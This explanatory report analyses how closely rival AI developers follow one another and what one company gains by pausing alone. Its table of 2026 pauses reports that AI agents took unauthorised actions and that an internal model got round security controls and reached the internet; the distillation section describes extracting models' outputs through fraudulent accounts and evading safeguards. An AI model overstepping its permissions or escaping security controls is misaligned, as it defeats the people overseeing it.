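Staff also take what they know to their next employer. Some researchers have moved from OpenAI to the smaller French company Mistral, for example, but others move to the richest companies, which can pay more. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' pay at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. It is not known how many months a follower saves by hiring a researcher from a leading company.

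### Proof that something is possible

Once one developer succeeds, the others know the goal is achievable and roughly where to look. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. Roger Bannister first ran a mile in under four minutes in May 1954, and John Landy did it less than seven weeks later.

The best-known case in AI is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released a preview of the first one, o1, on 12 September 2024 and gave few details of how it worked. DeepSeek released R1, which had similar abilities, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and very roughly guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

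How much DeepSeek worked out for itself is disputed. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* recounts OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek extracted o1's hidden reasoning. But DeepSeek also trained a version without any examples of reasoning to imitate. That model attempted problems with checkable answers, and training reinforced whatever had led to correct ones. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, cites this experiment as evidence that a developer can create a reasoning model without a teacher, although the result was less efficient and somewhat erratic. The experiment doesn't rule out that the released R1 learned from o1.

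A developer that understands a rival's new method immediately still has to train a model with it, which might take three months. So a developer that starts only after seeing the rival's release will usually cross the threshold more than three months after the rival. Those that cross within a few weeks of the leader, as OpenAI did in April 2026, must already have been working on something similar. Copying better explains the developers that arrive later. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 within seven months.

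### Distillation

A follower can also learn directly from the leader's model. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all complain that rivals distill their models without permission.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). An exchange is one request and the model's response.

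| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | – | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
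| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | – |
| SenseTime | – | No count (it bought other users' transcripts) | – |

Anthropic says these companies used thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude and saved the replies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reports that OpenAI made similar allegations about DeepSeek in a February memo to a congressional committee.

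Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) offers evidence that doesn't depend on the American companies. Reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry responded to such accusations in July by saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

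There is much less agreement on how far distillation closes the gap. Anthropic wrote that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on what they extract from American models. Anthropic is well placed to count exchanges, but it can't see how rivals used them, and it has a commercial interest in the dispute.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimated in his newsletter, Interconnects, that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges in the February report came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is enough to improve the later stages of a model's training, for which his own team used 20 billion tokens on one project. But he thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect, and he doubted that distillation was crucial for any of the three companies. At the same length per exchange, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic later attributed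 to Alibaba would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, although much of that text may be little use for training.

Distillation transfers some abilities better than others. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's output, one with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8% on a mathematics benchmark, close to R1's 97.3%. On difficult science questions, the same model scored 49.1%, against R1's 71.5%. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power a developer needs severalfold, but not tenfold.

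*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* is more sceptical. It argues that copied answers mainly give a model a good starting point, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Developers have to build the practice problems and run that training themselves. If American companies cut off access to their models, Chinese companies could pay human experts to write examples, as American companies already do, though this would cost more than copying.

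The question is hard to settle even for a single model, such as Kimi K3. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to make K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, quotes a Moonshot employee's sarcastic reply that the company must have trained a frontier model in the 15 days between Fable's public release on 1 July and K3's launch. But Fable 5 first became generally available on 9 June, 37 days before the launch. Both periods are very short for a whole training run, though 37 days might be enough to add some late training. The employee's reply also leaves out Anthropic's older Opus models, which were the target of most of the requests that Moonshot relayed in one ten-day period.

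Distillation might also explain why Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than on general tests. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model that learned from Claude would have seen few examples of advanced hacking. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up trying to extract Fable's hacking skills and turned to models with weaker safeguards. But Anthropic also reports that distillation can pass on dangerous biological and cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. Filters on a leader's model may therefore delay followers from reaching a threshold without stopping them.

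### Theft and matched releases

A thief who copies a model's weights immediately has all of its abilities, even if the developer never released it. Stolen methods or code save research time, but the thief still has to train a model.

No known theft of weights explains any of the crossings in the record so far. But there is some evidence of attempts to steal methods. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with taking trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slower progress in the United States would also slow China, partly because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and less to steal.

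Release dates can also cluster because a company holds back a finished model for a few weeks, or rushes its testing, to respond to a rival's launch. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, but that could easily be a coincidence. If two companies each release a major model every 60 days at unrelated times, a given release has about an 8% chance of falling within two days of one of the rival's. The chance of at least one such near-tie in a year is about 40%.

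### A common date and a private delay

Chips, published methods and investment move all developers' dates together, while other causes affect only one. A simple model separates the two:

developer's crossing date = common date + private delay

The common date is when the threshold comes within reach of a well-equipped developer. The private delay covers everything particular to one company, such as a failed training run, a shortage of chips or a decision to work on something else first. A developer's lag is then

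lag = (common date + its private delay) − (common date + shortest private delay)
= its private delay − shortest private delay

The common date doesn't affect the lags between developers. Suppose it is 1 January 2027 and three developers have private delays of 1, 2 and 5 months. They cross the threshold on 1 February, 1 March and 1 June, which is 0, 1 and 4 months after the first developer. If the common date were a year later, every crossing would also be a year later and the lags would stay the same.

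A forecaster can therefore be very unsure when developers will reach a threshold and still make a useful estimate of how many will cross it together. Suppose the forecaster's estimate of the common date for five developers has a standard deviation of 12 months, and the private delays that separate their crossing dates have a standard deviation of 3 months. Each developer's crossing date then has a standard deviation of about 12.4 months. A forecaster who treated the five dates as unrelated would expect them to be spread across several years.

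| | Five unrelated dates | Common date plus private delays |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between first and second | 8.3 months | 2.0 months |
| Average cluster size within 3 months | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Average cluster size within 12 months | 2.4 | Almost 5 |

For the same reason, past lags between developers are some guide to the lags at a threshold nobody has crossed yet, even if experts disagree by years about when it will be crossed.

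The model has limits. Some causes affect only some developers. For example, export controls delay Chinese companies but not American ones, which could produce two clusters several months apart. Distillation also ties a follower's date to the leader's release instead of to the common date, so the follower's delay grows if the leader doesn't release its AI model. Private delays, measured in months, may also change when the whole industry speeds up.

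### Secrecy and money

A leading developer can make its models harder to copy. Anthropic now gives users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, and it has added checks that block common tricks for extracting the rest. A developer can also restrict a model to selected customers. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil its restricted Mythos models.

OpenAI matched Mythos Preview within weeks despite the restrictions on it. Secrecy is therefore more likely to delay followers that depend on the leaders' output than to widen the gaps between the leaders.

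Differences in funding can also spread developers out. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. Developers use most of their computing power for experiments, so a poorer company tests fewer ideas. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said Chinese developers had turned to more efficient designs because they had less access to chips and capital.

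A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power need not fall further behind. If every developer's computing power grows fourfold a year, that developer will have as much as the leader has now in about 20 months. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, which at that growth rate corresponds to only a 2.2-fold difference in computing power. On these assumptions, followers make up the remaining factor of about 4.5 by using their chips more efficiently. This is consistent with Epoch AI's guess that distillation reduces the computing power needed by a factor of several.

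The lag will grow if the leaders' spending grows faster than everyone else's. Epoch AI expects American companies' new data centres to widen the gap with China in the near term, and quotes Tang Jie, chief executive of the Chinese company Z.ai, as saying it may already be widening. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes two ways an early lead can grow even without self-improving AI. A company with more users collects more data to improve its models, and one with higher profits can build more data centres. In RAND's model, rivals converge under some conditions, but under others the gap becomes effectively permanent.

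### A gap in time and a gap in ability

A lag of three months can mean a small or a large difference in ability, depending on how fast models are improving. If the length of task that a model can complete doubles at a steady rate, then

leader's task length / follower's task length = 2^(lag / doubling time)

When the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, a developer three months behind the leader can complete tasks about 59% as long as the leader's. If the doubling time falls to two months, the same lag reduces that to about 35%.

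| Doubling time | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 4.7 months | 1.6 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 2 months | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |

The first two rows are AISI's estimates of the doubling time for cyberattack tasks, which it revised from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI could not tell whether they showed a new, faster trend. The last row is hypothetical.

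If progress speeds up for every developer and the differences in ability stay the same, more developers will cross a given threshold within three months of the first. For example, a follower whose models can complete tasks half as long as the leader's is eight months behind at the slowest rate of progress in the table, but two months behind at the fastest.

Task length is an imperfect measure of danger. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard. A model that can complete tasks twice as long as another can isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. If both are already past a threshold, the difference between them may matter less than the fact that both need safeguards.

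### Whether automated research will let a leader pull away

The main reason to expect larger gaps between developers is that AI now helps build AI. A company with a better model might do research faster, build a still better model and keep increasing its lead. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) mentions a survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said automating AI research could lead to an "intelligence explosion", a rapid series of such improvements.

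Developers say the process has started. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. METR also found in its inspection that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that progress could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, though it called the size of the acceleration hard to predict.

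Faster research does not by itself increase how many months a follower is behind the leader. Suppose two developers each gain 1 point a month on a capability index until they reach 160 points, and 2 points a month after that because their models do more of the research. The leader reaches 160 three months before the follower. Once both are past 160, the gap between them has doubled from 3 points to 6, but the follower still reaches every level three months after the leader.

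The lag changes only if the second developer improves faster or slower from a given level than the leader did. The table shows three possibilities for a threshold at 190 points, which the leader reaches 15 months after passing 160.

| Follower's speed after 160 points | Months from 160 to 190 | Lag at 190 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points a month, the same as the leader | 15 | 3 months |
| 1.5 points a month, because it has fewer chips | 20 | 8 months |
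| 2.5 points a month, because it learns from the leader | 12 | None |

The second row describes how a leader could pull away. Epoch AI points out that a company with more computing power can run more copies of its best model as researchers. In April 2026, it judged the gains so far "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", though it expected that to change within a few years. A leader can also keep its best model to itself and use it for research.

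The third row is the case against. In an online post, Parker Whitfill imagines OpenAI using GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to train its own GPT-9 without having paid for the earlier steps. The follower would need access to GPT-8, however, and Whitfill expects developers to keep their best models for internal use. It would also need enough chips to train GPT-9.

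Automation is also spreading across the leading companies. Amodei describes it as starting "across the industry". Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted in February 2026 that every leading American developer would have the equivalent of tens of thousands of workers, and later hundreds of thousands, within a year or two. If all of them speed up together, much of the effect is that they all reach a threshold earlier, which doesn't change the lags between them.

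The public record doesn't yet show a leader pulling away. After the summer in which Amodei says progress accelerated, OpenAI and Google both matched or passed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 within six weeks of its release. But this evidence covers a short period, and release dates would not reveal a growing lead inside a company. Chinese developers could also fall further behind than others, because they have fewer chips to run automated researchers on.

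Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which studies rapid AI progress, take the possibility of runaway progress seriously but don't think the United States has a long lead. Lifland (2026) wrote on 1 December, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China was "nowhere near that long".

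## What one developer gains by pausing alone

In a unilateral pause, one developer stops or delays its work without a matching promise from anyone else. How long this postpones a dangerous capability depends mainly on how close the next developer is to reaching it.

### The lead sets the limit

Suppose the leading developer is about to cross a threshold and pauses for d months instead. The next developer is L months behind and carries on as before. Then

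delay to the world's first crossing = the smaller of d and L

If a rival is one month behind the leading developer, a six-month pause by the leader delays the first crossing by one month. The rival crosses the threshold first, and the leader follows five months later. The table shows the delay to the first crossing and the pauser's position afterwards.

| Length of pause | Rival 1 month behind | Rival 3 months behind | Rival 6 months behind |
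|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month; tied | 1 month; 2 months ahead | 1 month; 5 months ahead |
| 3 months | 1 month; 2 months behind | 3 months; tied | 3 months; 3 months ahead |
| 6 months | 1 month; 5 months behind | 3 months; 3 months behind | 6 months; tied |

The first two models able to take over AISI's test network, The Last Ones, appeared 16 days apart in April 2026, the first from Anthropic and the second from OpenAI. Going by those dates, a pause at Anthropic of either six weeks or a year would have delayed the first such model by 16 days. A pause at OpenAI would not have delayed it, because Anthropic's model came first.

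A developer can't see its rivals' unreleased models, so it has to guess L. Suppose the nearest rival has a constant chance of crossing, as in the standard patent-race model, and that its lag averages m months. The average delay from a pause of d months is then

m × (1 − e^(−d/m))

If m is two months, a six-week pause delays the first crossing by about 1.0 month on average, a six-month pause by 1.9 months and a twelve-month pause by 2.0. The first six weeks therefore produce about half of the delay that one developer can gain by pausing alone.

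The formula covers only the first crossing. A pause also means one fewer developer with a dangerous model, which helps if each developer might have an accident or have its weights stolen. If each has a 1% risk of such an event every month, the chance of at least one in a given month is 3.9% with four developers and 3.0% with three. The benefit is much smaller if a single careless release, such as an open-weight model, would do most of the damage anyway.

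### When rivals react

The formula also assumes that rivals neither slow down nor speed up. Some followers learn from the leader's models, so part of a pause may pass on to them. If a share s of the pause does, then

delay to the world's first crossing = the smaller of d and L + s × d

For a six-month pause with a rival one month behind, the delay is 1 month if s is zero, 2.5 months if s is a quarter and 4 months if s is a half.

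If only one developer pauses, s is probably low. A company that distills Claude can switch to OpenAI's or Google's models, which were about as good in autumn 2026. A rival that has caught up with the paused developer also has nothing left to copy from it. And s could be negative if a rival sees a chance to take the lead and works harder.

How soon a pause affects imitators also depends on what the developer pauses. Withholding a finished model from the public deprives them of it immediately, while delaying a training run affects them only from the date the model would have been released.

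A pause can be worthwhile even if it barely delays the first crossing of the threshold, because the developer can use the time to make its own model safer. A company with a three-month lead that needs six weeks to improve its security can do the work and still be first. Better security also helps protect that lead from theft.

Finally, a pause may persuade others that the developer means what it says about safety. The companies had several chances to send that signal in 2026. The August and early September entries below come from International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026), and the others come from Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

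| Date in 2026 | Developer | What it paused or delayed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some work | Possible Critical cyber capability |
| About 1 September | Anthropic | Some training and evaluations | AI agents had taken unauthorised actions |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most powerful models | An internal model had got round security controls and reached the internet |
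| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | A higher safety standard, with no incident behind it |

There is little sign that any of these made a rival stop. OpenAI and Anthropic each had their own problems, and Google released its much-improved Gemini 4 Argon in October. On 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Their proposal shows that the two companies had similar worries, but it was published within hours of the announcement, so it is very unlikely to have been a considered response to the delay.

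### What company policies say about rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both allow for competitors in their safety policies, in different ways.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to lower its own required safeguards in a capability area if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

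Anthropic's policy had a similar exception in a footnote in 2024 and 2025, alongside its main promise to pause if its protections fell behind its models. The company dropped that promise in February 2026. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

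Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. It replaced the old promise with three narrower ones, which were still in the July 2026 version.

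| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
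| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The promise to delay while in the lead has the same limit as the formula, because Anthropic commits to using up its lead but not to falling behind. None of the three promises requires a delay when a close rival has weak protections. This could easily happen, since about four developers usually reach a given level of general capability within six months, and only one of them needs to have weak protections.

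Anthropic can still pause in that case. Its policy says it would "strongly consider" doing so, and in April 2026 it added wording to clarify that it can pause whenever it thinks fit. OpenAI's policy is stricter on paper because its safeguards are mandatory unless it formally invokes the exception. In practice, both companies can continue if a competitor does.

These clauses became more than hypothetical on 10 November, when Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it meets that threshold. The company based its statement on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The filing therefore gives no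 date on which a particular model crossed it.

Anthropic may have been close to the threshold for months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed it. METR calculated that figures in the private version of the risk report implied a 1.97-fold speed-up in progress, just short of the required doubling. However, most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

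Even so, Anthropic would have struggled to find clear evidence that no competitor was about to build such a model. OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating for automated research, though by a less demanding definition, and the two companies' best models were the top two on Epoch AI's general index. The clause about being in the lead therefore probably did not require Anthropic to delay anything.

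### Anthropic's steps in November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model anyway, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. The company delayed it mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend.

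*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Both figures fit the measured gaps. But at the rate of progress over the two years to June 2026, six weeks adds about 1.6 points on Epoch AI's index, which is less than the margin of error on a single model's score.

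Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable. During that time, researchers can still use older models for that work and the new model for safety research.

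Outsiders had mixed feelings about Anthropic's training delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic has also begun to give independent evaluators access similar to its employees', so they may be able to check whether a pause is real. The delay came at an awkward time for a company that wanted to impress investors. Anthropic had gone public only 11 days earlier, raising $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

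The waiting period has a similar weakness, because if the 14 days start at an early checkpoint, or saved version, they may run out before the final model exists. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) offers one remedy. A developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint's exact weights, then wait a fixed number of days before using that checkpoint for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Training could continue during the wait, partly because blocking it would encourage developers to save fewer checkpoints for testing.

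### How much time the steps buy

The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of these steps, as did Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence. In the table, a superhuman AI researcher can fully automate AI research, and a top-expert AI can automate nearly all white-collar work. Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

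| Step | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Top-expert AI | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 months | Lifland |
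| 60- to 90-day wait | Top-expert AI | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

All of these numbers come from the AI Futures Project's own forecasting models. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes an earlier version, which predicts when AI will reach milestones from fully automated coding to superintelligence. It centres on the feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI. In the autumn 2026 version, computing power grows at a fixed rate of about 180% a year, however fast research goes.

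The six-week delay has little effect in such a model because research doesn't stop. Anthropic's staff and existing AI models keep running experiments, and the January training run can use whatever they learn. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low, but even twice that would be under a week.

A waiting period does more because it applies to every new model, and each wait delays the next model by slowing the research behind it. But a 14-day wait sets progress back by much less than 14 days, since researchers can still use the previous model. If they work at 80% of the speed they would reach with the new one, each wait would set them back 2.8 days, and six waits about 17 days.

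The mathematician Olle Häggström made a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumed six more generations of Claude before AI gets beyond Anthropic's control, and no progress during each 14-day wait, which gives 6 × 14 = 84 days. He meant this as a generous estimate, and it is more than twice Gould and Bostock's 37 days.

Lifland's estimate differs from Gould and Bostock's mostly because they measured the delay to different milestones. A 14-day wait delays the superhuman researcher by about 14 days, the top-expert AI by about 28 and superintelligence by about 37. The delay grows because lost time accumulates, so the estimates are consistent. But both come from closely related models, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

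A different model of AI research could give different answers. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) changed one assumption, making AI improve only slowly at judging whether a promising result will be useful in the real world, and the predicted date for top-expert AI moved from June 2027 to February 2029. If AI contributes less to research, withholding a new model for two weeks slows progress less. But a slower path also leaves time for more generations of models, and therefore more waits, so the total slowdown could be larger or smaller.

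The estimates also depend on who has to wait. Amodei proposed the 60- to 90-day period as part of a law for frontier companies, and Lifland's estimate for it assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Only Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version. The estimates are best read as how long the rule would delay a leading developer that follows it, assuming no rival overtakes that developer.

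When one developer pauses alone, the formula at the start of this section applies to its total delay. Suppose Anthropic alone keeps up the 14-day wait and reaches superintelligence 37 days later than it would have. If its nearest rival is three months behind, the world gains the full 37 days. If the rival is 16 days behind, the world gains only 16 days, and Anthropic finishes 21 days after the rival. A lead much longer than one wait may still be shorter than the total delay. A delay of 2 to 3 days would be shorter than almost any lead.

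These delays are all much shorter than what Amodei has said he wants. In his September essay, he wrote that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If delays kept growing in proportion to the wait, Gould and Bostock's result implies that a one-year delay would require every developer near the front to wait almost six months per model. According to annawang, the AI Futures Project has briefly discussed a stricter version, in which only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier could help with AI research.

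### Whether to stop alone

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop development if it no longer believed that. In the meantime, he wants the whole industry to slow down, and he presents Anthropic's measures as first steps towards laws that would also bind its competitors.

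Häggström thinks this gets the ethics wrong. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. He objects that Amodei recommends waits of 60 to 90 days but will not adopt them without guarantees from OpenAI and others. He supports a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", under which a leading company would halt its work and explain why to the public.

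The usual reply is that stopping could make a disaster more likely by leaving the work to less careful people. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, gave an illustration in which things have an 80% chance of going well if the careful company builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. With those numbers, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely.

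That depends on two things the example leaves out. One is the chance that stopping brings about a general halt. Suppose the odds of a good outcome after a general halt are 95%. The careful company should stop if the chance of causing one is at least

(odds if it stays − odds if it leaves) / (odds after a general halt − odds if it leaves)

With Dearnaley's numbers this is (80 − 60) / (95 − 60), or 57%. Few people would give a lone pause that much influence.

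Whether a careful company should pause alone also depends on how much difference it makes by staying in the race. If a rival will have an equally powerful model a few weeks later, the careful company doesn't decide the outcome by itself. If its presence raises the odds of a good outcome only from 60% to 70%, pausing needs just a 29% chance of leading to a general halt to be the better choice. Close rivals therefore reduce both the time gained by pausing alone and the benefit of staying in the race.

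Lifland and his colleagues would pause for a different purpose. They want AI research to stop as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. A determined attempt to negotiate an international slowdown would follow. If negotiations failed and China seemed set on racing, they would have research resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040.

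That last condition answers part of Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, because a pause shorter than the lead doesn't give the lead away. But the relevant lead is America's over China, which has averaged about seven months. Anthropic could not carry out the plan alone with OpenAI only weeks behind, so the other American companies would have to stop too. The two sides also disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei hopes a year or two would help greatly, while Lifland doubts anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. Either amount is longer than the American lead, so both would need China's cooperation or some way to slow China down. Amodei's September plan includes talks with China and export controls on chips.

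The writer Zvi Mowshowitz questions whether Anthropic needs to be first. Amodei argues that a leading company can move the rest of the industry towards better safety practices, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's race for capability encourages others to race too, and that he considers even its safety standards badly inadequate. He also points to Amodei's concession that a company can set an example without leading, though a less powerful one. If that is right, Anthropic would lose some, but not all, of its influence over other companies' safety practices if a pause dropped it to second place.

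## Whether others copy the first developer to adopt a safeguard

A developer that won't stop development unless its rivals do can still adopt a safeguard first and hope they copy it. If they do, the field becomes safer without any developer needing a long lead or a signed agreement.

### How a practice passes between companies

Amodei calls this kind of copying a "race to the top", which he distinguishes from a race to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says rivals can adopt safety methods that a company publishes, and companies competing for talented staff have to match the good practices that attract them. He adds that detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry.

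Amodei's most specific example is recruitment. Many of the people Anthropic has hired chose it partly because of some responsible practice, and when one of them accepts an offer, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

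Amodei doesn't name a practice that spread this way, and outsiders can't check the conversations. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the rival a false impression of what recruits care about. The message also reaches only companies that compete for the same people, including OpenAI and Google but probably few Chinese developers.

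Laws can spread a safeguard to more developers. Once one company has adopted it, lawmakers can see that it is feasible, and that company has a reason to want its competitors required by law to adopt it too.

Amodei concedes that a company can still set an example from second place, but he does not estimate how much influence it would lose by not leading. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's pursuit of the lead spurs its rivals to race too, and this objection is stronger the less influence a company would lose in second place.

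### Holding back a model

OpenAI made an early attempt to set an example in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It feared that people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published only a much smaller version. In its announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November.

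Some other developers did follow OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. In an update on 20 August, OpenAI named two teams that had adopted similar staged releases, one at the software company Hugging Face and one from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. It also reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Nobody had published a full-size model by then.

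Two days later, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published one. They put the cost at about $50,000 of computing power and argued that withholding a model gave little protection when so many people could build it. A single group had ended the norm, even though most of the groups able to break it had kept to it for six months.

The other groups had little to lose by waiting, since few of them could have made money from such a model. Far more money was at stake on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about a dozen large companies and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

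OpenAI did not copy this restriction. Sixteen days later, it released GPT-5.5, which was about as good at cyberattacks, to its paying customers. Ordinary users got a model with safeguards against dangerous cyber requests, while security professionals who verified their identity could apply for fewer restrictions through a program called Trusted Access for Cyber.

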